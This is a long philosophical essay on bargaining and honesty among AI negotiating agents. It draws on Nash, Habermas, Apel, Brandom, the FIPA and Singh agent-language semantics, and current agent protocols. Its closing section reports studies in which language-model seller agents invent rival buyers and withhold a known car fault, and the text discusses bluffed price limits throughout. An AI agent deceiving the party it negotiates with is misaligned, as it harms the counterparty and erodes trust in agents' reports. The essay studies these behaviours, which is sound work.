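John Nash's "The Bargaining Problem" (1950) gave the standard account of how leverage affects a deal. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller unsold. The price then determines how the two principals split the 100, and both agents know this.

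Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, without modelling the offers and counteroffers. The settlement should leave no possible gain unused, and it should treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and it should not change if deals the parties would not have chosen become unavailable. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured from what it would have without a deal.

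In this example, the rule gives each side its fallback and then splits what remains equally. If the seller would have *a* without a deal and the buyer would have *b*, the price is

(100 + *a* − *b*)/2.

| Situation | Seller without a deal | Buyer without a deal | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Another buyer has offered 40 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
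| Seller can make the buyer lose 20 | 0 | −20 | 60 | 40 |
| The same, but it costs the seller 10 | −10 | −20 | 55 | 45 |
| Each can make the other lose 20 | −20 | −20 | 50 | 50 |

The seller might be able to cause the loss of 20 by withdrawing support for machines the buyer already owns. The seller's agent does not have to lie about this or about the offer of 40. It gains by describing its position accurately, and would gain less if the buyer's agent didn't believe it.

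The buyer does worse against a seller that has another customer than against one that can hurt it, so banning threats would not remove power from bargaining. Two agents that can inflict the same loss on each other divide the 100 equally, so equal power does not rule out threats. A bargain can therefore meet the demand for equal standing without meeting the demand for freedom from threats, or the reverse.

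Nash's conditions include a kind of equality, because his rule never favours a party for being the seller or the buyer. The seller gets 70 only because it has an alternative to this deal. This equality is much weaker than the equal standing that Habermas and Apel have in mind.

The price of 70 also depends on how the talks might end. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that an alternative has less effect if a party can take it up only by choosing to leave. The seller's agent would not leave to collect 40 from another buyer when it could get 50 by staying, so the other buyer's offer affects the price only if it exceeds 50. The price of 70 is right if the talks may collapse against both agents' wishes, for example because a trading platform cuts them off at random, leaving the seller to accept the 40. A threat to cause a loss is similarly weak if carrying it out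 would cost the seller 10, because the buyer's agent may doubt that the seller would do it once the talks had failed. Nash assumed in his later work on threats that the parties could commit in advance to carrying them out.

### Threats as claims to power

In a 1988 essay collected in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) explains what happens to validity claims when a speaker turns to threats. He imagines someone who asks an acquaintance to give money to a third person. If no friendship, debt or similar tie entitles him to ask, she can answer, "No, you have no right to ask that of me." But suppose she knows that the third person wants the money for a crime, and the speaker adds that if she refuses, he will tell the police how deeply she is already involved.

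In Habermas's terms, the speaker has replaced a validity claim with a power claim. The force of his words now depends on what he can do to the buyer, as the force of a bank robber's "Hands up!" depends on the gun. The buyer can answer, "No, you have nothing you can use against me," but this disputes only whether the threat will work. A good argument offers reasons that could convince anyone, while a threat gives a reason only to a particular person in a particular situation. The threat of losing support for its machines may persuade this buyer to pay 60, but it gives no one else a reason to think the goods are worth 60.

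Habermas's position is less clear than the example suggests. In the 1988 essay he writes that openly strategic speakers undermine all three validity claims. In an essay from 1996 he accepts that a hearer can challenge a threat as insincere ("You don't really mean what you are saying") or as resting on a false assumption. On the later view, then, a threat still involves claims to truth and sincerity in some form, but no claim to rightness.

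The buyer's agent may still raise the question of rightness by saying, "Your contract obliges you to support those machines until March." Habermas allows for this when a threat has a normative background, as a legal threat of punishment does. But the fact that the buyer's agent can object does not show that the seller's agent claimed to be in the right. If the seller's agent has said only "Pay 60 or lose your support," it can answer that it said nothing about its rights.

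It is also hard to separate threats from ordinary demands. Habermas thinks that someone who makes a bare demand, backed by no norm, assumes she can reward compliance or punish refusal. He still counts the demand as communicative action in the weak sense if she is sincere and her factual assumptions can be challenged. "Pay 65" could then be communicative, while "Pay 65 or I will sell to someone else" would be a threat, even though it gives the buyer's agent more information. Habermas would answer that a threat is meant to deter, and that this purpose matters more than what the threat announces. That is plausible for a robber's threat, but an agent that mentions another buyer may be both informing and pressuring its listener.

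Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) offers another test for threats. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. A seller who turns to another customer leaves the buyer no worse off than if they had never met. A seller who withdraws support it owes leaves the buyer worse off than the buyer was entitled to expect. But if the support was a favour that the seller could end at any time, the answer is less obvious. We therefore often need to know what the parties owe each other before we can say whether one is coercing the other. Bargaining doesn't determine what they owe, which makes it hard to derive a ban on coercion from the nature of bargaining.

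### Fair bargaining

In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas accepts that lawmakers cannot settle everything by argument. Shiakides (2010) describes Habermas's solution in *Practical Rationality with a Practical Intent*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University. When interests conflict and no argument reconciles them, the parties may bargain, using threats and promises. Each accepts the resulting compromise for its own reasons, because it expects to do at least as well as it would without one. But if the parties have unequal power, their gains may be very unequal.

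Habermas therefore requires fair procedures, which give all the interested parties "an equal opportunity for pressure". The parties still bargain strategically, trying to influence one another. The connection with discourse is indirect. People must be able to justify the procedures to one another in a moral argument, but they settle the terms by bargaining. Habermas thinks a law that results partly from such bargaining can be legitimate.

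Labour law is a familiar attempt to do something similar. An employee who bargains alone usually has more to lose than the employer if they don't agree. Laws that allow employees to bargain together and to strike give the weaker side more means of pressure, rather than forbidding pressure. In Nash's terms, they narrow the gap between the two sides' fallbacks.

Habermas applies the requirement to lawmaking and leaves most economic dealings to markets that operate within the law. On his view, the people affected could argue over the rules of a marketplace for AI agents, such as whether an agent may threaten to disrupt an unrelated service. The agents could then bargain as hard as those rules allowed. Applying the requirement to every sale would be very demanding. To give the buyer in the example equal leverage, somebody would have to find it an alternative as good as the seller's or stop the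 seller from using its own. Even equal alternatives would not guarantee equal results, since AI models differ in how well they bargain.

This division of labour is sensible, but it means that fairness comes from outside the bargaining. On Kettner's account, people who silence an objection ruin their own inquiry, but a seller's agent that uses an offer of 40 to obtain 70 does not ruin a negotiation in the same way, because it was seeking a good price and got one. The buyer's agent may agree that prices normally come about like this. The demand that the seller's agent give up its advantage is a moral one, and perhaps a good one, but the agent could reject it without misunderstanding what bargaining is.

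If the seller's agent called 70 a fair price, however, it would be making a claim about rightness, and the buyer's agent could ask why having another customer makes a higher price fair. Bargainers often make such claims. Damele, in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*, quotes Elster's view that purely self-interested actors may be "forced or induced" to speak the language of impartial argument. In constitutional debates, they appeal to overall efficiency or to individual rights.

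A delegate who defends his state's advantage as a right that belongs to every state makes it harder for himself to deny that right to others later. Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. It works only if the negotiator appeals to fairness in the first place and an audience notices inconsistencies and can punish them. Two agents haggling in private may have no such audience, and an agent that meets each buyer only once can use a different principle with each.

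### Dealing with people who may not reciprocate

Apel is stricter than Habermas about what counts as a justified agreement. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he compares deals based purely on interest to a truce between mafia groups, but he does not ask people to negotiate as if everyone else were ready to argue in good faith.

Apel discusses Kant's claim that one may not lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. In disarmament talks, Apel argues, neither side may simply rely on the other's candour. He thinks the same applies to nearly everyone, because nearly everyone is responsible for somebody, if only a family. He calls states, families and individuals that have to look after themselves "systems of self-assertion", and accepts that those responsible for one may have to act strategically.

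Discourse ethicists call this problem part B of their theory. Part A justifies the principle that those affected should settle conflicts by argument, and part B concerns how to act responsibly while others cannot be trusted to follow it. In the essay, Apel answers that people may keep the means to defend themselves, including law enforcement at home and a balance of power abroad, but must also work over the long term towards conditions in which argument could replace strategy. Between states, for example, he hopes that power politics will give way to talks that resemble discourse, although he thinks such talks will depend for some time on a balance of power.

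A seller's agent that followed Apel's advice might refuse to reveal its principal's limit to a stranger who could exploit it. If a trading platform proposed a register in which agents could check one another's rival offers, the agent or its principal would have a duty to support the proposal, even if the seller sometimes profited from not having a register. Apel's answer would therefore place some limits on a hard bargainer beyond any single negotiation.

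Apel's limits on strategic behavior are difficult to enforce. An agent can nearly always find some reason to distrust the other side, and if both agents act on their distrust, each gives the other evidence that it was justified. The long-term duty is supposed to prevent strategy from becoming permanent, but nobody can tell from one negotiation whether an agent is fulfilling it. Apel also addresses his advice about when to depart from the ideal to people who already accept that argument should settle their conflicts. It gives an openly strategic agent no reason to adopt it.

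Apel claims in the same essay that a human being, as a user of language, can never have a *purely* strategic relationship with others. He argues that people must share meaning and truth with one another to think validly at all. If he is right, even the hardest bargainer belongs to a community in which people sometimes talk in order to understand. But the dispute here is about conduct towards a particular buyer, and a member of such a community can still be entirely strategic towards that buyer.

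### Can bargaining itself be communicative?

Habermas and Apel both place bargaining outside discourse. Shiakides thinks this concedes too much. If two people have different goals and no shared norm or value settles the matter, under Habermas's original scheme they can pursue those goals through each other only strategically. Shiakides calls such goals egocentric, though they need not be selfish. For example, a seller's agent seeking a high price for its principal has an egocentric goal.

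His example is John, who wants to borrow a book from Mary. She hasn't promised to lend it, and they have no joint project that requires it. According to Habermas's scheme, John can only try to influence her. Yet he could tell her honestly why he wants the book and let her decide whether she has a reason to lend it.

Shiakides finds the basis for an alternative in Habermas's own account of weak communicative action. Someone who makes a sincere request also assumes that the hearer has reasons of her own to agree. Shiakides argues that this assumption is a further validity claim, which Habermas overlooked. It concerns the hearer's wishes and interests, so the speaker's sincerity alone cannot establish it. The seller's agent makes such a claim when it says, "At 62 you would still pay less than your current supplier charges." The buyer's agent may reply that its principal cares more about fast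 delivery, and the two can then look for a better deal by exchanging reasons.

Negotiating agents often don't know what would suit the other side, and they can find out only if both are reasonably candid. Habermas's contrast between agreement and pressure tends to obscure this large part of real negotiation. Even candid agents may fail to reach a deal, because there may be no price that both can accept, or one may see that it could get more by applying pressure.

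To deal with these cases, Shiakides adds a principle of equal treatment, under which neither party may put its own goals ahead of the other's. Negotiators who accept it settle for the best deal they can reach without pressure or deception, even if one of them could have gained more by using them. He calls this communicative negotiation. It differs from Habermas's fair bargaining because the parties treat each other's interests as reasons to respect, whereas fair bargaining only gives them equal power to press those interests.

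Shiakides admits that honest negotiation is sometimes the most profitable strategy, in which case nobody needs the principle. He replies that the parties often cannot know this until the end, so they must accept equal treatment from the start. That does not follow for a strategic agent, which could begin honestly and switch to pressure if pressure proved more profitable.

The principle also needs a justification. Shiakides thinks discourse already presupposes it, because people who give up coercion and deception must treat all relevant reasons equally, and in a negotiation those reasons include everyone's interests. But this argument has the same problem as Habermas's derivation of the principle of universalisation (U). The rules of argument require the seller's agent to listen when the buyer's agent explains what its principal needs, and to judge the explanation on its merits, but they don't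 require it to give those needs as much weight as its own principal's.

An agent that represents someone else may breach its duty if it gives the other party's interests equal weight. A seller would probably dismiss an agent that had pursued the buyer's interests as seriously as the seller's. Both principals could agree in advance to instruct their agents to weigh interests equally, but the norm would then come from that agreement, not from the act of negotiating.

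Equal treatment does not settle the price either. If the seller really has another offer of 40, one might give each party the same gain over its fallback, which leads to a price of 70. One might instead ignore the fallbacks and give each 50, or favour whichever principal needs the money more. Each proposal has its defenders, and choosing between them requires a view about fairness that the negotiators may not share.

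### What an openly hard bargainer relies on

Suppose a seller's agent says, "I want as much as I can get. Another buyer has offered 40, and here is the offer. I will not discuss my limit." The agent has deceived nobody and has not claimed to be fair. Of the three norms, it relies most on sincerity, but only about certain matters. The buyer's agent must believe that the seller will deliver at the price the seller's agent names, and will turn to the other buyer if the talks fail. If nobody believed such statements, the seller's agent could not make threats or promises.

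Even here, evidence can partly replace trust. The agent has shown the other offer, and a deposit or an enforceable contract could secure delivery. The agent does not need the buyer's agent to trust it about anything else, such as how little the seller would accept. Needing to be believed also does not commit it to a norm of sincerity, since a successful bluff would serve it just as well. It has a reason to be honest when others can check what it says or will remember a broken promise.

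The hard bargainer relies on equal standing only in a limited sense. It must treat the buyer's agent as able to understand an offer, to accept or refuse it, and to bind its principal by accepting. Without that authority, the agent's acceptance would be useless to the bargainer. A bank robber, by contrast, needs the cashier's compliance but not her authority to make contracts. Treating the buyer's agent this way doesn't imply that it may question every statement, that it should have as much time or information as the bargainer, or that its principal's interests matter equally.

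Bargaining relies least on freedom from coercion. People can bargain under threat, as when two states negotiate a ceasefire while their armies are still fighting, or a kidnapper haggles over a ransom. A seller usually wants a contract that a court will enforce, as well as the buyer's agreement, and in many legal systems a party can escape a contract it signed under duress. This gives the seller's agent a good reason not to threaten the buyer unlawfully. But the reason comes from contract law, and it would not apply if the agent could collect the money before anyone could complain.

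## Can an AI agent make a claim it is answerable for?

A human broker who lies about having a rival bid has still made an assertion, so others can ask him to back it up or withdraw it. The same is true of the seller's agent only if an AI system can make assertions, and several philosophers deny that language models can. If they are right, an agent that says "I cannot go below 60" has not claimed anything, and it can neither keep nor break a norm of sincerity.

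### Performance without agency

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses Habermas's theory to argue that chatbots communicate without being communicative agents. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance, the use of language, and competence, the knowledge behind it. Chatbots perform impressively, but Monti thinks they lack communicative competence, because raising a validity claim requires a relation to something beyond language. A claim to truth relates the speaker to the objective world, a claim to rightness to a social world, and a claim to sincerity to the speaker's own inner life.

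On truth, Monti points out that a language model has no experience of the world, and that its statements derive statistically from texts other people wrote. This describes a chatbot that answers from its training better than it describes a negotiating agent. The offer of 70 is probably recorded in an email or a database. A human broker who has never met the other buyer knows about the offer only from that record, and an AI agent with access to the record can consult it too. If the buyer's agent says "Show me the offer," either the broker or the AI agent in his place can send the record. The broker also knows from his own life what it is to want something and pay for it, but he doesn't need this knowledge to answer the challenge.

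An agent has more trouble making a claim to rightness on its own behalf. Monti says that judging whether a remark is appropriate depends on relationships between people who share a lifeworld, Habermas's term for the background practices and assumptions they have in common. When the buyer's agent objects, "You agreed to deal only with us until Friday," the seller's agent can look up the agreement and stop mentioning the other buyer. But the seller made that promise, and it protects the seller's relationship with the buyer, so although the agent can apply the norm, the claim to be acting rightly seems to belong to its principal.

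Monti's case is more persuasive for sincerity. People show their sincerity by acting in line with the states of mind they profess, and he holds that language models have no subjective states for their words to match. Monti's earlier article, *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), adds that they have no actions beyond their writing. That is no longer true of agents that accept bids, place orders and make payments. If the seller's agent says "I cannot go below 60" and accepts 58 a minute later, anyone can see that its statement was a poor guide to what it would do. The statement was a lie only if the agent believed something different when it spoke, and philosophers still dispute whether language models have beliefs.

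Monti has a further reason for denying that these systems are communicative agents. Communicative agents can question the norms they follow and change course for reasons, whereas a chatbot cannot contest or revise its developers' guidelines, such as a ban on a word. A seller can likewise forbid its agent to name the other buyer. A human broker might tell the seller that this rule is losing it deals, but an agent could write the same message if its instructions allowed it to. Monti would probably count the message as more performance, because the seller and the developers decide whether the rule changes. Many employees also can't change the rules they work under, though they can resign.

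He considers whether better explanations would help, such as a system showing which sources shaped its answer. He thinks this would bring a chatbot closer to the give and take of human conversation but would not make it a conversation partner. He therefore calls such systems "linguistic machines", speakers that perform without agency.

Monti is writing about conversations between chatbots and people. If he is right, two AI agents negotiating with each other are not communicative agents either. Their principals would be bargaining through them, and the agents would be producing text that resembles an argument without arguing. Apel's charge of self-contradiction would then apply to no one.

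### Judging speech by how it behaves

People can evaluate what an AI system says without first settling what goes on inside it. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) asks which norms a chatbot's speech should meet and remains agnostic about whether such systems could have minds. If someone asks an assistant about the weather in London and it answers "It's raining," the answer is true if it is raining there. Other utterances need other standards. Advice, for example, is good if it suits the listener's goal and the listener has reason to pursue that goal. So when a selling agent says "My instructions rule out anything below 60," the claim is true or false depending on its instructions. When it tells the buyer "You should take 62 while you can," the advice is good only if taking 62 would serve a goal the buyer has reason to pursue.

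*From LLM to LDM* (Lakel, 2025) defines an artificial speaker by what it demonstrably does and proposes four criteria. The speaker should carry ways of speaking and arguing over to new material, hold a coherent position when challenged, comply with the norms of the community that uses it, and have a traceable history. The buyer's agent could test coherence by asking about the limit in five ways and seeing whether the answer stays at 60. A traceable history matters if developers retrain the seller's agent between the sale and the buyer's complaint, because someone then has to establish which version spoke and what instructions it had. This becomes harder with every generation of copies.

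On a functional reading, an agent is sincere if what it says fits the information and aims on which it otherwise acts. If the seller's agent reports a firm offer of 70 and then sells to somebody else for 62, its conduct is evidence against its report, whatever its inner life is like, because an agent acting on such an offer would not take 62. An investigator with access to the agent's records could also check whether it had ever received the offer.

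One objection is that identical words can come from different processes. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that how we should take a text depends on what produced it. Suppose two agents both say "I cannot go below 60." One has read that figure in its instructions, while the other has learned in training that the sentence raises prices. Only the first agent's statement tells the buyer's agent anything about the seller. But a functionalist can accept this without appealing to inner states, because the two agents would behave differently in other circumstances. If the seller lowered the limit to 55, the first agent would say 55 and the second would still say 60.

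An agent that bluffs consistently is harder to classify. A seller's agent might be allowed to sell at 50 but always say its minimum is 60 and walk away from 59, because it profits from a reputation for firmness. Its statement is false as a report of its instructions but accurate as a forecast of its behaviour. Whether the statement is sincere on the functional reading depends on which of the two the buyer's agent could reasonably take it to be.

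### Assertion as a public commitment

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994) without relying on the speaker's inner states. To assert something is to undertake a commitment, and a speaker is entitled to the commitment if she can give adequate reasons for it. Her hearers keep track of her commitments and whether she is entitled to them, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

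Suppose the seller's agent says that another buyer has offered 70. The buyer's agent notes that the seller's agent is now committed to this claim and to whatever follows from it, including that another buyer exists. It asks to see the offer. If the seller's agent produces a genuine document, it has shown that it is entitled to its claim. If it produces nothing, it loses the entitlement but remains committed until it withdraws the claim. No one needs to know what the seller's agent believed to determine its commitment or entitlement.

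Entitlement matters because hearers pass claims on. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), an article on overstatement by language models, uses Brandom's account to argue that if a speaker claims more than she is entitled to, her hearers may treat the claim as established, and the mistake spreads into reasoning that nobody will hold her accountable for. For example, the buyer's agent might report to its principal that such goods now fetch 70, and the principal might raise its budget for the whole year.

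On Brandom's account, a seller who says "I cannot go below 60" is committed to turning down 58 and to explaining the limit if the buyer asks. An agent that then accepts 58 has broken that commitment or must take it back. These commitments give the buyer most of what it wants from sincerity. But it is still an open question whether the agent has undertaken the commitment or people have merely attributed one to it.

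In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's own theory to deny that language models undertake commitments. In his view, a committed speaker holds a position in a practice: others can challenge and sanction the speaker, who bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. A model's output is only a proposed move, and people decide what it is worth. Fenoglio thinks better models would not change this, because no behaviour, however impressive, can show that a system holds such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

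Fenoglio also holds that an output no human ever reads has no communicative standing. But two trading agents may exchange forty messages that nobody reads, and at the end the buyer may owe 62. He could reply that the buyer gave the messages their standing in advance by authorising its agent. That is reasonable, but it means that the messages create obligations as soon as the agents exchange them, even if the obligations fall on people.

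Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar verdict. To assert anything, they say, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model with only its initial training fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but the model still fails the second.

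It is unclear what would count as sanctioning the seller's agent. If a trading platform keeps a deposit when the agent's claim proves false, the seller loses the money. If the platform lowers the agent's rating, other agents may stop dealing with it, and its developers may replace it. A dishonest broker faces similar consequences but, unlike the agent, cares about them. If a sanction has to matter to whoever receives it, present agents probably can't be sanctioned. But a rating system that feeds into training might be enough if a sanction only has to make false claims rarer. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) treats the conflict between the case for chatbot assertion and the objections to it as a real dilemma.

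Even if agents could undertake commitments, that alone would not make their actions communicative. In an essay published in English in 2000, Habermas objected that Brandom's hearers resemble spectators who record what a speaker has claimed, whereas a person being addressed has to accept or reject the claim. Two agents could each keep a perfect record of the other's commitments and use it only to find weaknesses. An agent might therefore be answerable for its claims, in Brandom's sense, and still act only strategically.

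### Whose sincerity?

A human broker also speaks for someone else, and the broker's sincerity is not always what matters. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the person who utters words, the person who composes them, and the person whose position they express, whom he too called the principal. An ambassador who reads out a statement may only utter it. A negotiating agent usually both composes and utters its words, but the position they express is the seller's.

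Suppose the seller would accept 50 but tells its agent that its minimum is 60, and the agent repeats this to the buyer's agent. The agent has accurately reported what it was told, and the seller has deceived the buyer through it. Now suppose the seller tells its agent the truth and asks it only to get a good price, and the agent claims a minimum of 60 because such claims tend to get a better price. The seller has deceived nobody and may never learn what the agent said. If Monti is right that the agent has no beliefs, nobody was insincere, yet the buyer has paid too much because of a false statement.

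The buyer needs someone to answer for the statement, whether or not anyone lied. Monti proposes that people act as "moral proxies" for what AI systems say. They would disclose that a machine wrote the text and be ready to respond when others challenge its claims. He thinks the system's owners, developers and users share responsibility with those who spread the text. This fairly describes who contributed to a falsehood, but a buyer who has lost money could be sent from one contributor to the next for a long time.

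Courts tend to look for a single party to hold responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything or believed what it said.

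*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) allows that a machine's output can serve as a proxy assertion if a human principal authorises or adopts it, even if the machine itself cannot assert. It also distinguishes accepting responsibility for a claim from giving evidence for it. A hearer may want both, but someone can do either without the other. If a seller promised to compensate the buyer for anything false the seller's agent says, the buyer's agent would still have no evidence that the offer of 70 exists.

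### An "inform" that requires belief

Engineers met these problems in the 1990s, when they tried to design a common language for software agents from different companies. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body, took the speech acts of Austin and Searle as a model. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA 2002) defines 22 acts, including "inform", "request", "propose" and "refuse". An agent doesn't have to support every act, but it must follow the standard's definition of any act it uses.

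Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a proposition φ only if

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ).

Here B*ᵢ*φ means that *i* believes φ, Bif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. The seller's agent may therefore inform the buyer's agent that another buyer has offered 70 only if it believes this and doesn't think the buyer's agent already has a firm or tentative view on it. The intended effect, B*ⱼ*φ, is that the buyer's agent comes to believe it. FIPA adds that this depends on how far the buyer's agent trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

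If the buyer's agent has already said that it doubts there is another buyer, the seller's agent must use a different act and "disconfirm" the proposition that no other buyer exists. The two acts require the same sincerity and differ only in what the sender thinks the receiver believes.

The standard thus turns Habermas's claim to sincerity into a condition for performing the act. A receiver is entitled to conclude that the sender believes the message and wants the receiver to believe it too. An agent that invents the offer of 70 has sent a message labelled "inform", but by FIPA's definition it has not informed anyone. The standard therefore makes a lie more like a programming error than a defective assertion for which we would ordinarily blame the speaker.

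FIPA knew that negotiators would find this too strict. It concedes in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside the standard's scope. An agent that wants to keep its limit secret can send a "refuse" message instead. The standard also formally treats accepting a proposal as informing the other side of one's intentions. FIPA notes there that negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids, since an agent may bid one price and be prepared to accept another, and leaves this for a future extension. So the seller's agent could not truthfully inform anyone that its limit was 60 if it was 50, and even an ordinary opening bid was hard to fit into the formal definitions.

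### From beliefs to commitments

The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised a more basic objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (2000). He argued that companies build their agents independently and in different ways, so there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe or intend. If the meaning of "inform" depends on the sender's beliefs, then nobody outside can tell whether an agent is using the word correctly. Even if the buyer's agent discovered that no rival offer exists, this would not prove a breach of the standard, because the seller's agent might have mistakenly believed in one. In lecture slides from his course on *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), Singh writes that compliance is "impossible under mentalism". He also complains that the condition about what the receiver already knows makes the language inflexible.

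Singh replaces beliefs with public commitments. In each commitment, a debtor owes something to a creditor, and the rules of a social group apply to both. Messages create commitments and later events fulfil, cancel or break them, so anyone who has seen the messages and events can check whether an agent has complied.

He takes the content of these commitments from Habermas's three validity claims, which he calls objective, subjective and practical. An agent that sends "inform" commits itself to the message being true, to believing it, and to being justified in sending it. For the rival offer, the buyer's agent could check the objective commitment by asking for the document, and the practical one by asking how the seller's agent learned of the offer and whether it was free to mention it.

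The subjective commitment still concerns a belief that nobody can inspect, but the belief has a different role than in FIPA's standard. Under FIPA, the act takes place only if the sender holds the belief. In Singh's scheme the act takes place anyway, and the sender is then on record as believing what it said. If it later accepts 62, the buyer's agent can cite the acceptance as evidence against it. A liar in Singh's system has therefore informed someone and breached its commitment, which is much closer to how people treat lies.

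Habermas uses the three claims to explain how speakers come to agree for reasons, while Singh uses them to define what counts as a violation. An agent can satisfy Singh's definitions without caring whether anyone agrees. To be answerable, it also needs someone behind it who can pay, since a debtor with no assets has little to lose from breaking a commitment. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* accepts that outsiders can verify commitments but not mental attitudes, and notes that researchers had not yet formalised or understood commitments well enough.

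### Rules of discourse as software

An agent's commitment to give reasons is of little use if its language gives other agents no way to ask for them. Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons noticed that FIPA's agents could inform, propose and refuse but had no proper way to argue. In "Locutions for Argumentation in Agent Interaction Protocols" (2004), they proposed five more acts: assert, question, challenge, justify and retract.

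An agent that asserts something takes on an obligation to justify it if another agent questions it, and the protocol keeps a public record of such obligations. To question an assertion is only to ask for its justification. To challenge it is stronger, because the challenger also has to give reasons against the assertion if someone asks for them. In the sale, the exchange might run as follows:

1. The seller's agent asserts that another buyer has offered 70.
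2. The buyer's agent challenges this, which obliges both sides to have reasons ready.
3. The seller's agent justifies the claim by citing a dated email.
4. When questioned about its own doubts, the buyer's agent cites last month's sales, none of them above 55.
5. The seller's agent finds that the email concerned different goods, and retracts.

McBurney and Parsons drew directly on discourse ethics, using Habermas's ideas and Alexy's rules of discourse in "Risk Agoras" (2000), a framework for public debate about technological risks. With Michael Wooldridge, they later listed standards for judging argumentation protocols, including inclusiveness (the rules don't shut out qualified agents), fairness between participants, transparent rules, and room for participants to change their minds. In "Games That Agents Play" (2002), they also showed how to embed one kind of dialogue in another. For example,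 two agents can suspend their haggling, argue about whether a rival offer exists, and resume with the result. This resembles the step from ordinary talk to discourse in Habermas's theory.

A platform that enforced such a protocol could prevent the seller's agent from answering a challenge with "58, then" and require it to justify or retract its claim before the bargaining continued. But software can enforce the form of an answer more easily than its quality. An agent can "justify" its claim with a forged email, and the platform will record the obligation as met. The agent may also follow every rule only because the platform rejects any other message. In that case the norms of argument govern the agent's conduct even though only the people who wrote the protocol have accepted them.

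### What current protocols make checkable

Agents built on language models can talk to each other in English, so the newer protocols mostly don't specify what messages mean. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent has a card that lists its provider, its skills and how to reach it. Other agents can send it messages and tasks, and track whether it has completed, failed or rejected a task. A2A lets agents cooperate without access to one another's memory, tools or internal workings. As Singh wanted, nothing in the protocol depends on what an agent believes, but A2A doesn't adopt his commitments either. A message carries text, files or data, and the protocol doesn't require the sender to back up what the text claims.

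Payment protocols are more demanding, because a bank or a merchant has to know who agreed to what. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. When a person approves a purchase on the spot, the merchant signs a list of the goods and the price, and the buyer then signs to accept it. If the buyer will not be present, they can sign a mandate in advance that tells their agent what to buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, published the same month, lets a shopper's software give a merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a fixed amount.

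These signatures mainly establish authority. They can show that the buyer authorised its agent and that the merchant offered these goods at this price. They don't show that the goods are of adequate quality, or that anything the agents said while negotiating the price was true. The table applies the same technique to the claims in the sale, including some that the published protocols do not cover.

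| Claim | What a signed record can show | What the other side must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| "I act for the seller" | The seller's key signed the authorisation | Nobody stole or misused the key |
| "The price is 62, including delivery" | The seller agreed to these terms | The seller will deliver |
| "I cannot go below 60" | The seller gave its agent this limit | The seller will not change it |
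| "Another buyer has offered 70" | Someone signed an offer of 70 | The bidder is independent and means it |
| "62 is a fair price" | Only the evidence cited for it | The judgement that this evidence makes 62 fair |

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* helps with the middle rows by distinguishing a system's ability to certify its own computation from its grounds for the claim it makes publicly. A system may have the first without the second. A signed log might prove that the seller's agent correctly worked out a limit of 60 from its instructions, even though the seller would be willing to accept 50. A seller who knows that its agent must prove its limit also has a reason to sign a false one. The seller can authorise 60 in the morning and, if the goods don't sell, 55 in the afternoon. Both times, the agent could truthfully say that it "cannot" go lower, but this would tell the buyer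 little about the seller.

Proving authority to pay can also reveal too much. If a buyer's agent shows a mandate with a maximum of 80, the seller's agent has no reason to accept 62. The buyer's agent therefore needs to prove that it can pay the price under discussion without revealing its maximum, and cryptographers have methods for doing this. With such a proof, the seller's agent would no longer have to trust the buyer's agent about its authority, but it would still have to decide whether to believe that 62 is the most the buyer is willing to pay.

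## How do AI agents speak when they negotiate today?

Neural networks that had to invent their own signals could misreport little more than a position or a preference. Agents built on large language models bargain in fluent English and can make any claim a human seller can. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already have AI agents that handle deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Researchers mostly study such agents in made-up deals, where they can compare an agent's claims with the information it has.

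### What they say about goods, plans and prices

Language-model agents have the same incentive as the seller's agent to invent a rival buyer. *EvoEmo* (2025), a study that selected agents for the prices they obtained, gives a white lie about "another interested buyer" as an example of a tactic that works when price is the only goal.

Other experiments tried to count dishonest statements. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the seller's agent knew about a transmission fault and had to get the highest price it could. Each pairing of models negotiated 100 times while a monitoring system looked for deception. All the seller models withheld the fault when it threatened their goal. The monitor flagged 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations between two copies of a very small model, and 83 between two copies of a much larger one. It could flag several deceptions in one negotiation, so these figures are not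 percentages of dishonest sellers. Across all the pairings, deception did not simply rise or fall with model size.

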